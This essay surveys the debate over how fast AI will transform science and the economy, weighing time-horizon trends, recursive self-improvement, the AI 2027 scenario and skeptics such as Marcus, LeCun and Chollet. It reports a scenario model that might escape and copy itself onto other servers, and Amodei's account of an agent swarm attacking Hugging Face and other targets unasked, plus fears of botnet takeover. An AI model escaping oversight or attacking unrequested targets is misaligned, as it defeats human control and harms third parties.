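# How skeptics and enthusiasts weigh the slow progress of current AI systems against the prospect of rapid change

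## What skeptics and enthusiasts disagree about

Skeptics and enthusiasts about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over how soon and how deeply it will change science, work and the economy. Enthusiasts expect rapid, far-reaching change within about a decade, whether they welcome it or fear it. Skeptics doubt this because they see limits in the systems or in how fast a society can adopt them. Both groups are judging the same systems, mainly large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can produce text, computer code and long chains of reasoning.

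In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and two colleagues, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity growth was still small.

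Others can check the proof without relying on Anthropic's word. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of an argument follows from the ones before. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, no person has yet read the whole proof.

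The proof's implications for AI are less settled. In *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Gulf News reported two mathematicians' first reactions, from before the certification. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, called the result the biggest thing that had ever happened in mathematics and doubted that any human had been about to find it. Nestor Guillen of New York University understood from Alpöge's account that the AI had worked "more like a tool". Both readings have some support. International Business Times reports in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

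The economic finding also calls for caution, because Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before that year's newest models, and they think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity. The Business Times article *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) collects Wall Street forecasts that put American growth in 2027 at an ordinary 1.9 to 2.5 percent. These are good evidence of what mainstream economists expect but rather weak evidence about AI, since such forecasts seldom anticipate a break in trend.

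"Slow progress" now refers to reliability, work without human supervision, and measured economic effect, since test scores have risen fast. Unsupervised work is also improving quickly, though the level is still low. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 paid freelance jobs, the share of jobs that the best model completed to a human freelancer's standard rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026, as Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The test leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that run for months.

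### The terms of the dispute

Capability is what a system can do at its best under test conditions, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats or varies a task. The difference matters most in long jobs. If a job has twenty steps and a single uncorrected error spoils the result, a system that gets each step right with probability 0.95 has about a 36 percent chance of succeeding (0.95 to the twentieth power). At 0.99 per step, the chance is about 82 percent. Real steps are not independent, and a system that catches its own errors does better, but this calculation shows how a model can answer nearly every separate question correctly and still fail at most long assignments.

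Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, has for several years tracked a related measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A ten-hour horizon at 50 percent means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. It does not mean the model can run unattended for ten hours, and the horizon is much shorter for work that must be done properly nine times in ten.

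Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all mental work, but definitions differ enough to affect predictions of when it will arrive. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that AI equal or exceed human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. The systems of 2026 arguably meet this lower standard, but they don't meet OpenAI's, since the best model fails most freelance jobs.

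Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes it as the step that one side expects to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, counts code editors and compilers as early stages of the same process, since programmers have long used software to write better software. In an interview that Timothy B. Lee discussed in his newsletter Understanding AI in October 2025, Karpathy said an "intelligence explosion" had in this sense been under way for decades. Enthusiasts use the term more narrowly for a loop in which AI replaces the human researchers and improvement speeds up.

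Diffusion, finally, is the spread of a technology into products, work habits, organizations and law.

### Two speeds, three positions

People who argue about the pace of AI are often arguing about both how fast the systems improve and how fast they change the world. Evidence about one does not carry over to the other without further argument. Flat productivity figures do not show that models have stopped improving, because even a useful technology can spread slowly. Factories took some forty years to make wide use of the electric motor after its first commercial sale. Similarly, an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that accountants will soon be out of work.

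How fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it affect each other, and much of the disagreement is about how. If firms try AI and give it up, the firms may be slow to adapt, or the systems may have a weakness that benchmarks missed. A sufficiently capable system, on the other hand, might spread quickly because firms would have to change very little to use it. Lee reports that many enthusiasts expect "drop-in remote workers", AI that a company could hire as it hires a person, without redesigning its operations first. He thinks this is unlikely, and expects firms to spend years, and whole economies perhaps decades, reorganizing around AI as they did around earlier technologies.

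The three main positions combine views on the two disputes. People who believe change is near think that the systems are improving quickly, that AI will soon take over much of AI research, and that the rest of the world will have to change within years as a result. *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is a well-known statement of this view.

Others think present methods will fall short because the systems lack something that larger models and more training will not supply. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Thompson quotes, says that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot yet perform any 2022 job from start to finish. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, points to their persistent errors and wants companies to build specialized tools for particular problems.

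The third position is that society will absorb AI slowly even if the technology advances quickly, because organizations, regulation and habits take time to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

One person can hold views from more than one of these positions. Karpathy expects agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to take a decade to mature. He thinks several major changes in training methods must come first, which is close to Chollet's view. He also expects AI to spread so gradually that it will never stand out in figures for economic output, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

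AI does best where answers can be checked easily and beyond dispute, because a model in training can then learn by trial and error from a clear signal. This bears on all three points. Hastings-Woodhouse gives it as a reason why benchmark scores in mathematics and coding have risen faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs, where feedback is late, mixed or contradictory. Fisher and Severini report a similar argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that without good information about the desired outcome, an AI must learn mostly from human behavior and is unlikely to do better than the humans it copies. The contrast of late 2026 fits this account, since Lean can check every line of a proof exactly and nothing comparable exists for running a department. A skeptic can therefore accept the Riemann result without conceding much. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the same observation can also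 support the enthusiast, because AI excels at the mathematics and programming that AI research requires. If AI can speed up its own development, it may not stay weak at running a department.

### An older map of the debate

Fisher and Severini divide the field differently, into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly alter society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. "Strong" and "weak" describe how certain a person claims to be about the long run, and have little to do with how dramatic a future the person expects.

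Strong transformationalists think the outcome is inevitable. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued this in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended the claim into a law of accelerating returns that runs from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Weak transformationalists think the outcome is likely if certain conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conditions are that current technological trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible.

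Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts but reach different conclusions from enthusiasts. The physicist Theodore Modis accepts much of Kurzweil's method but fits a different curve to the data. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, refuse to make such forecasts because they think either that nobody can meaningfully predict technology that far ahead or that nearer problems deserve the attention. Acemoglu similarly limited his estimate of AI's economic effect to ten years.

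Fisher and Severini find three questions underlying the split between the camps. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether anyone could recognize it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that it is impossible. But this question matters less to the dispute about speed than its place at the top of the list suggests. The Riemann proof is valid whether or not Claude understood it, and an employer deciding whether to replace a freelancer only needs to know whether the work is good.

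Skeptics and enthusiasts also disagree about what time frame suits a technological prediction and, relatedly, whether growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit and follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The usual formula is K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). Early data are therefore enough to estimate the growth rate but leave the ceiling almost undetermined, so two people can fit the same points equally well and disagree completely about what comes next. Kurzweil told Modis that they differed only over when the curves would flatten. Forecasts that assume a ceiling can also be wrong. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and got a plateau of about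 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising.

They recast the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and growth accelerates. For the pessimistic case, they cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity, the progress each researcher yields, halves about every thirteen years. At that rate, a society must double its research effort every thirteen years to keep its pace, which human populations cannot do indefinitely. The estimate does not settle the dispute, because enthusiasts and skeptics disagree about whether AI systems could supply the extra researchers.

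Fisher and Severini conclude that the answers to all three questions are beyond scientific proof and that transformationalists carry the heavier burden, since they need a favorable answer to each. This argument is persuasive against Kurzweil, but less so against an enthusiast who extends a measured trend by three or four years and attaches a probability to the result. Such a forecast can soon be publicly shown to be wrong, and Fisher and Severini acknowledge that the weaker form of the position is easier to defend. Their two camps also fail to separate how fast AI systems improve from how fast the world changes. The Federal Reserve economists, who find small effects now and expect large ones later, don't clearly fit in either camp.

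### Speed and hope

Not everyone who expects fast change looks forward to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted a future that is "unimaginably great". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In a dispute about pace, both count as enthusiasts because they expect rapid change. So does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows them, and that the speed of the advance is frightening. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current systems, has attributed the difference between hopeful and fearful experts to temperament.

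Doubters vary just as much. Karpathy calls himself very bullish on technology. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry's finances, expects OpenAI to collapse and possibly drag other technology companies down with it. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet, and are skeptical only of the claim that it will break the pattern those technologies followed. As Thompson stresses, they never claimed that AI was unimportant.

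## The case that rapid change is near

Most people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years reason from a trend and a mechanism. The trend is the growth in what AI systems can do, and the mechanism is the use of those systems to build better ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. The measured ability of AI systems has grown exponentially.
2. Critics have repeatedly named some failure as a basic limit of the systems, and developers have repaired it within a few generations of models.
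3. The abilities next in line include those that AI research requires.
4. Automating AI research would speed up progress in AI, and more capable AI would then speed up everything else.

Enthusiasts rely mainly on METR's time horizon as evidence of exponential growth. It has lately doubled about every four months, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI's part in the company's own research. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

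### Failures that went away

Anthropic gives three examples of abilities that AI systems once lacked but later acquired: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving linguistic riddles. It suggests that AI systems may also acquire "research taste", the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

This argument generalizes from past cases, so it depends heavily on which cases are chosen. A list of repaired failures leaves out the ones that persist. Arvind Narayanan described some of these in a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, April 2025). He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected dependable assistants almost at once because they thought only capability was missing. Half a dozen other obstacles then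 turned up, including unreliability, cost and the ease with which hostile text can hijack an agent. Repairs can also be uneven. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model, lets it go first, and wins every time. One newer model correctly stated that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but still confused taking turns with moving simultaneously.

The record of repairs therefore supports the claim that a given failure is probably not permanent, but it gives much weaker support to any particular date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, hold a similar view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk later in 2025, they agreed that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They thought developers would plausibly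 fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten.

Cotra expects many failures to disappear together because she thinks they share a cause, which is a better reason than extrapolating from past progress. AI systems are still worse than people, she thinks, at noticing and correcting their own errors and at learning from few examples. If those two skills reached human level, companies might not have to make AI reliable one occupation at a time. She suggests that models could develop the skills by training on games, code and simulations, where they can easily get a lot of practice. After ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only ten thousand real examples of legal work instead of ten million.

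In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo had reasoned similarly in 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks that require many steps and corrections, and that companies had hardly begun to train for those tasks.

Both versions depend on transfer, or whether skills learned where data are plentiful carry over to work where data are scarce. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would count against his view, but neither he nor Cotra could name a satisfactory test of it, since it is hard to confirm that a model has not already been trained on the material it appears to be learning.

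### Why AI research might come next

Much of AI research resembles work that AI already does well. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and try again. An AI that did this part would speed up research even if it never developed good research taste, because each human researcher could direct far more experiments.

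How far recursive self-improvement can go depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. Lifland, who has tried to estimate the quantities involved, calls very fast self-improvement plausible but very uncertain.

### Why modest effects do not trouble enthusiasts

Thompson observed that in May 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, long thought vulnerable to automation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen don't see such facts as a problem for their view that rapid change is near. In a joint essay in Asterisk, they and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people move to the remaining tasks,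 which limit the overall pace. An AI with close to human ability would be different because it could move to those tasks too.

Cotra adds a reason why outsiders might see little change until late. She worries that AI's real-world impact will be "back-loaded", because companies will apply AI almost exclusively to research on better AI and hardware. They would earn enough to keep going, but would not bother to perfect a personal assistant that is hard to build now and would be easy after a burst of progress. She also distinguishes when AI will replace the last human job from when it will first have explosive consequences. When the last job is replaced depends on the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, while the first explosive consequence could come from a harmful use that neither regulators nor customers hold back.

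A low level of ability today need not mean a long wait for rapid change. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and has large effects only when it crosses a threshold. Two years before the crossing, six doublings remain and the ability is at 1.6 percent of the threshold. One year before, it is at 12.5 percent, and it covers the last half of the distance in the final four months. If the threshold is really ten times higher than estimated, the crossing comes only about thirteen months later.

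The calculation shows that small effects now are compatible with large ones soon. It gives no reason to think the threshold is near, since an ability at 1.6 percent could also be about to stop growing. The calculation also assumes a sharp threshold. If usefulness rose in proportion to ability, the economy would show an eighth of the full effect a year before the full effect arrived, and statisticians would almost certainly notice.

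Cotra's picture of companies that neglect their products has held up only in part. Narayanan objected at the time that companies had been forced to put much more work into products than they had hoped, and by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row. But coding agents are among Anthropic's main products, and it also uses them to automate its research, so it can serve customers and pursue self-improvement with much the same work.

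### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Lifland had an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

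AI 2027 tracks the pace of research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, makes as much progress in training methods in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | AI inside OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1: quick at well-specified coding, poor at long tasks | 1.5 |
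| January 2027 | Agent-2: almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3: better and faster than the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies working as a large research organization | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4: better at AI research than any human | 50 |

Agents in 2025 are unreliable, but OpenBrain concentrates on making them useful for AI research because it wants to stay ahead of American and Chinese rivals. Agent-1 helps to produce the data and code for Agent-2, which then trains almost continuously. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. Its stated reason is that its safety team finds the model might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which intensifies the race.

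In March, OpenBrain uses two new methods to build Agent-3. One lets a model reason in dense numerical form instead of written words. The other lets a model work slowly and expensively on hard problems, then trains a successor to reach the same answers quickly. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast, because it requires more than coding. OpenBrain uses the extra coding labor to build exercises that train Agent-3 in skills it still lacks, such as research taste and large-scale coordination. By September, Agent-4 has overtaken human researchers, and in December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

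AI 2027 accounts for bottlenecks, although critics say such scenarios ignore them. In it, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 run at fifty times human speed, but progress in training methods is only fifty times faster because experiments need scarce computing power. Training methods account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so making progress in training methods ten times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. It remains open whether the bottlenecks are as loose as the scenario assumes.

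The public learns of all this late, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027. By then, the company's internal research is already running at ten times the normal speed. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and another in which the company slows down and people survive.

Lifland told AXRP that the forecast has two parts: AI might fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and AGI, here meaning AI broadly better than humans, might follow within months or a year. He thinks AGI would probably follow faster if coding were automated early. Early automation would mean AI had needed less computing power and fewer new methods than many had supposed, and getting from there to AGI would probably take less of both too. Late automation would suggest a slower path from there to AGI.

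None of AI 2027's authors presented its scenario as certain. 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They considered their forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, and thought the progress from research engineer to superhuman ability, which the scenario places in 2027, could be up to about five times slower or faster. Many of the details are individually improbable, as Lifland acknowledges. The scenario is more useful for testing whether its steps can follow from one another than for predicting dates.

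### What the laboratories said in 2026

AI companies also made the case in 2026. Anthropic described several possible futures, including one in which the trend stalls and one in which AI does most of the development work while people set its direction. It considered a stall unlikely, saying that every capability it could measure had followed the same curve and none had yet leveled off. It also said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has put the chance of reaching full recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

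In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

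He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek worldwide coordination. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, which implies that he thinks those levels are close. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still rejected a halt to development.

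Anthropic has a large financial interest in being believed. When it published its June report, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). By September it had confidentially filed a draft of the required documents, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Claiming that its product is about to transform the world is useful to a company preparing to sell shares, even when the claim is a warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they conflict with its interests.

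This interest is a reason to discount statements that only the company can check. One example is Amodei's remark about the summer, for which he cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own work. The interest matters less for results that outsiders can reproduce. *AI 2027* is more independent, but not entirely, because its team includes a partner in a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

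### Which curve, and what would count against it

An exponential fit does not rule out the S-curve that Modis favors. Anthropic concedes that its own exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, because more data and computing power may not produce judgment or because chips and electricity may run short.

The data also don't rule out faster than exponential growth, and the early dates in *AI 2027* depend heavily on that possibility. Lifland told AXRP that the original model gave 45 percent weight to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45 percent to faster growth and 10 percent to slower. In a later model he put 90 percent on faster growth. His main reason is conceptual. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year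 tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five.

Even if this is right about where AI is heading, it may be little help in predicting when AI will get there. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 4/(1 − q) months, which is under seven years if q is 0.95 and about 33 years if q is 0.99. If q is 1, the horizon never becomes infinite. Yet the first six doublings take roughly 21, 23 and 24 months respectively, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Lifland's model uses a measure of computing power and efficiency instead of calendar time, but it has the same problem. He named the shape of the curve as one of the model's biggest limitations, along with wide disagreement over how long a horizon full coding automation requires. He chose the shape mostly by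 intuition and gave past data only a little weight.

The back-loaded argument has a different weakness. It predicts small effects until shortly before very large ones, so a lack of impact can never count against it. Narayanan compared the policy case built on it, in structure though not in substance, to demanding costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow without warning. He asked for a continuous indicator, tied to the real world, that people could watch in the meantime.

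Enthusiasts reply that they do give dates for intermediate signs. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher that August. Anthropic says that if its trend holds, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Lifland's model also implies a rough deadline. He expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow within a few years because nobody can sustain the present rate of investment. Progress should then slow too, unless AI has taken over much of the research by that point. Several years of slower growth without such a takeover would count against the argument, whereas today's weak productivity figures do not.

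These commitments only partly answer the charge of unfalsifiability. The stated margin is five times slower or faster, so missing one predicted month proves little, and the most informative signs would appear inside companies. Cotra therefore proposed watching whether controlled trials at AI companies show that their own systems make staff much more productive, and whether those systems begin to lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that such evidence would substantially change his views.

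Amodei's embedded evaluators could in principle collect it, and he wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. Karpf doubts that they will stay independent without government backing. He expects that an evaluator who does the same work as a company's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company.

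## The case that present AI methods will fall short

Some skeptics accept that developers have fixed many of AI's past failures but think the remaining ones come from the methods themselves. In the best-known versions of this argument, the deficit is variously weak generalization, a poor grasp of the physical world, an inability to learn on the job, or weak abstraction. Proponents usually think that the industry is taking the wrong approach or that human-level AI is further off than it looks, not that it is impossible. Yann LeCun, for one, has founded a company to build it.

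### Generalizing beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, holds that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases far from it. He called this the most basic limit of language models in a January 2026 interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (*AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐*). He thinks AGI is possible but will require both "neurosymbolic" methods, which combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, and ideas that nobody has had yet.

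Marcus told Communications of the ACM that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but that approximating a function is different from learning it. For example, suppose a program stores the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and draws straight lines between them. It gives 56.5 for the square of 7.5, close to the correct 56.25. But for the square of 1,000, it extends its last line and gives 189,100 instead of 1,000,000. A program that had learned to multiply a number by itself would get both right.

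Marcus thinks real networks also do worse on cases unlike their training examples, even though they fit far subtler curves. In 1998 he described several cases of what researchers now call distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples a system learned from and those it has to handle in use. He recalls in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that his small networks could generalize a little, but their errors grew systematically worse further from the training examples. He therefore predicts that systems will have trouble with unusual cases, however good their average scores are.

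Some of the evidence that present AI methods will fall short is weaker than it looks. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus cites an Apple paper in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, so a model that lists every move may fail because the answer is long, even if it has learned the rule.

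In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty, and the success rates of reasoning models still swung strongly from one variation to the next. A system that understood the solution should do equally well on every variation. But the reasoning models also did clearly better than ordinary language models, so the flaw may be shrinking.

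Marcus's view of the newest systems is more generous than his reputation suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called OpenAI's September model impressive and probably a real advance. He thought the key unknown was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), from November, focused mostly on the industry's finances. He still considered the models unreliable and poor at following instructions, and he doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the investment.

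### A model of the physical world

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because they handle sequences of symbols well but do not understand the world those symbols describe. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (March 2026), he says they are becoming really good at generating code, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

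His company, AMI, raised about $1 billion to build "world models", which learn from sensor data to predict the effects of actions. Much of what a sensor records is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. AMI's models are meant to leave out such details and predict an abstract summary of the scene. An agent with a good world model could work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

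LeCun supports his view with a calculation, reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* on the Chinese site DoNews (杨, 2026). A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-like pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. He says this is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or some 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in at least as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models take from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

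The byte count alone does not support the conclusion. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing, whereas text contains knowledge that people have already condensed. People born blind reach normal intelligence without this visual data, though they also learn about objects through touch and movement. Leading AI models now learn from images as well as text, and by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

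LeCun's argument therefore gives better grounds for doubting household robots than for doubting AI mathematicians. 杨 links it to a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who extends the argument to science. Zahavy thinks language models lack the creative leap of human genius, and that an AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas or writes code. The Riemann proof is some evidence against this view, although a human steered Claude toward the approach that worked. If AI research needs little physical intuition, LeCun could be right about what the models lack and progress could still accelerate as enthusiasts expect.

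### Learning on the job

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, Andrej Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern and asked why nobody would yet hire one. One reason he gave was that agents lack "continual learning", meaning a user can't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

Language models have two kinds of memory. Training leaves a permanent but blurred record in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Karpathy compared this record to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The text available to the model during a session works more like a person's working memory. Patel, the interviewer, estimated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 kept about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text and 320 kilobytes for each token in the current session, about 35 million times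 as much.

Karpathy thinks the models have no way to move experience from the second kind of memory to the first. He thinks people do something like this during sleep, when the brain turns the day's events into lasting knowledge. A model starts every session in the same state. Patel suggested that the ability might emerge by itself if developers rewarded models for remembering things across many sessions, but Karpathy was not persuaded. If he is right, an agent will still be like a talented new hire on the first day, even when it has detailed notes from earlier sessions.

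He also criticized how models learn during training. In reinforcement learning, a model might attempt a math problem a hundred times and reach the right answer three times. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. A person would review the solution and work out which steps had helped.

He drew an example about recursive self-improvement from his own work. He had spent about a month writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot from start to finish, and found coding agents of little use. He had written his own method for synchronizing eight processors, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before. Because AI research consists largely of such code, he took this as a reason to expect slower progress than *AI 2027* describes.

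He soon revised that judgment. By December 2025 he was leaving about 80 percent of his coding to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, though he still complained that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. In October 2026 he wrote that the most advanced AI could do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. These later remarks are about how much agents can get done. They don't address whether a model can retain what it learns from its own experience, so that part of his 2025 case may still hold.

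### Abstraction and understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies whether AI systems grasp abstract ideas or reproduce familiar patterns. She and her colleague Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, for instance, *rst* should change to *rsu*, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. They then changed the alphabet. In one version, *b* and *u* are swapped, so *b* comes after *t* and the answer becomes *rsb*.

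*Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, in Science News, reports that people did well with both normal and altered alphabets, while every GPT model tested did worse with the altered ones. A system with a general idea of "the next one in order" should be able to apply it to any order. The result is good evidence about those models, but they are several generations old.

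According to an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, Mitchell thinks that reasoning models depend heavily on memorization but are gradually improving where good data exist. A commenter who is evidently Mitchell replied that she would rather be called an AI scientist than an AI skeptic.

François Chollet goes further than Mitchell, arguing that being good at a problem is different from being good at acquiring new skills. He reserves the word intelligence for the latter. He wants to combine the intuition of language models with a search for small programs that solve the problem at hand. His ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles to measure how well a system acquires new skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on the third version, and 99 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from the ARC Prize organization that Marcus reproduced. These scores count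 heavily against any flat claim that systems built on language models cannot cope with novelty. But the puzzles are tidy and self-contained, and success on them may not carry over to messier problems.

### Dreyfus's first-step argument

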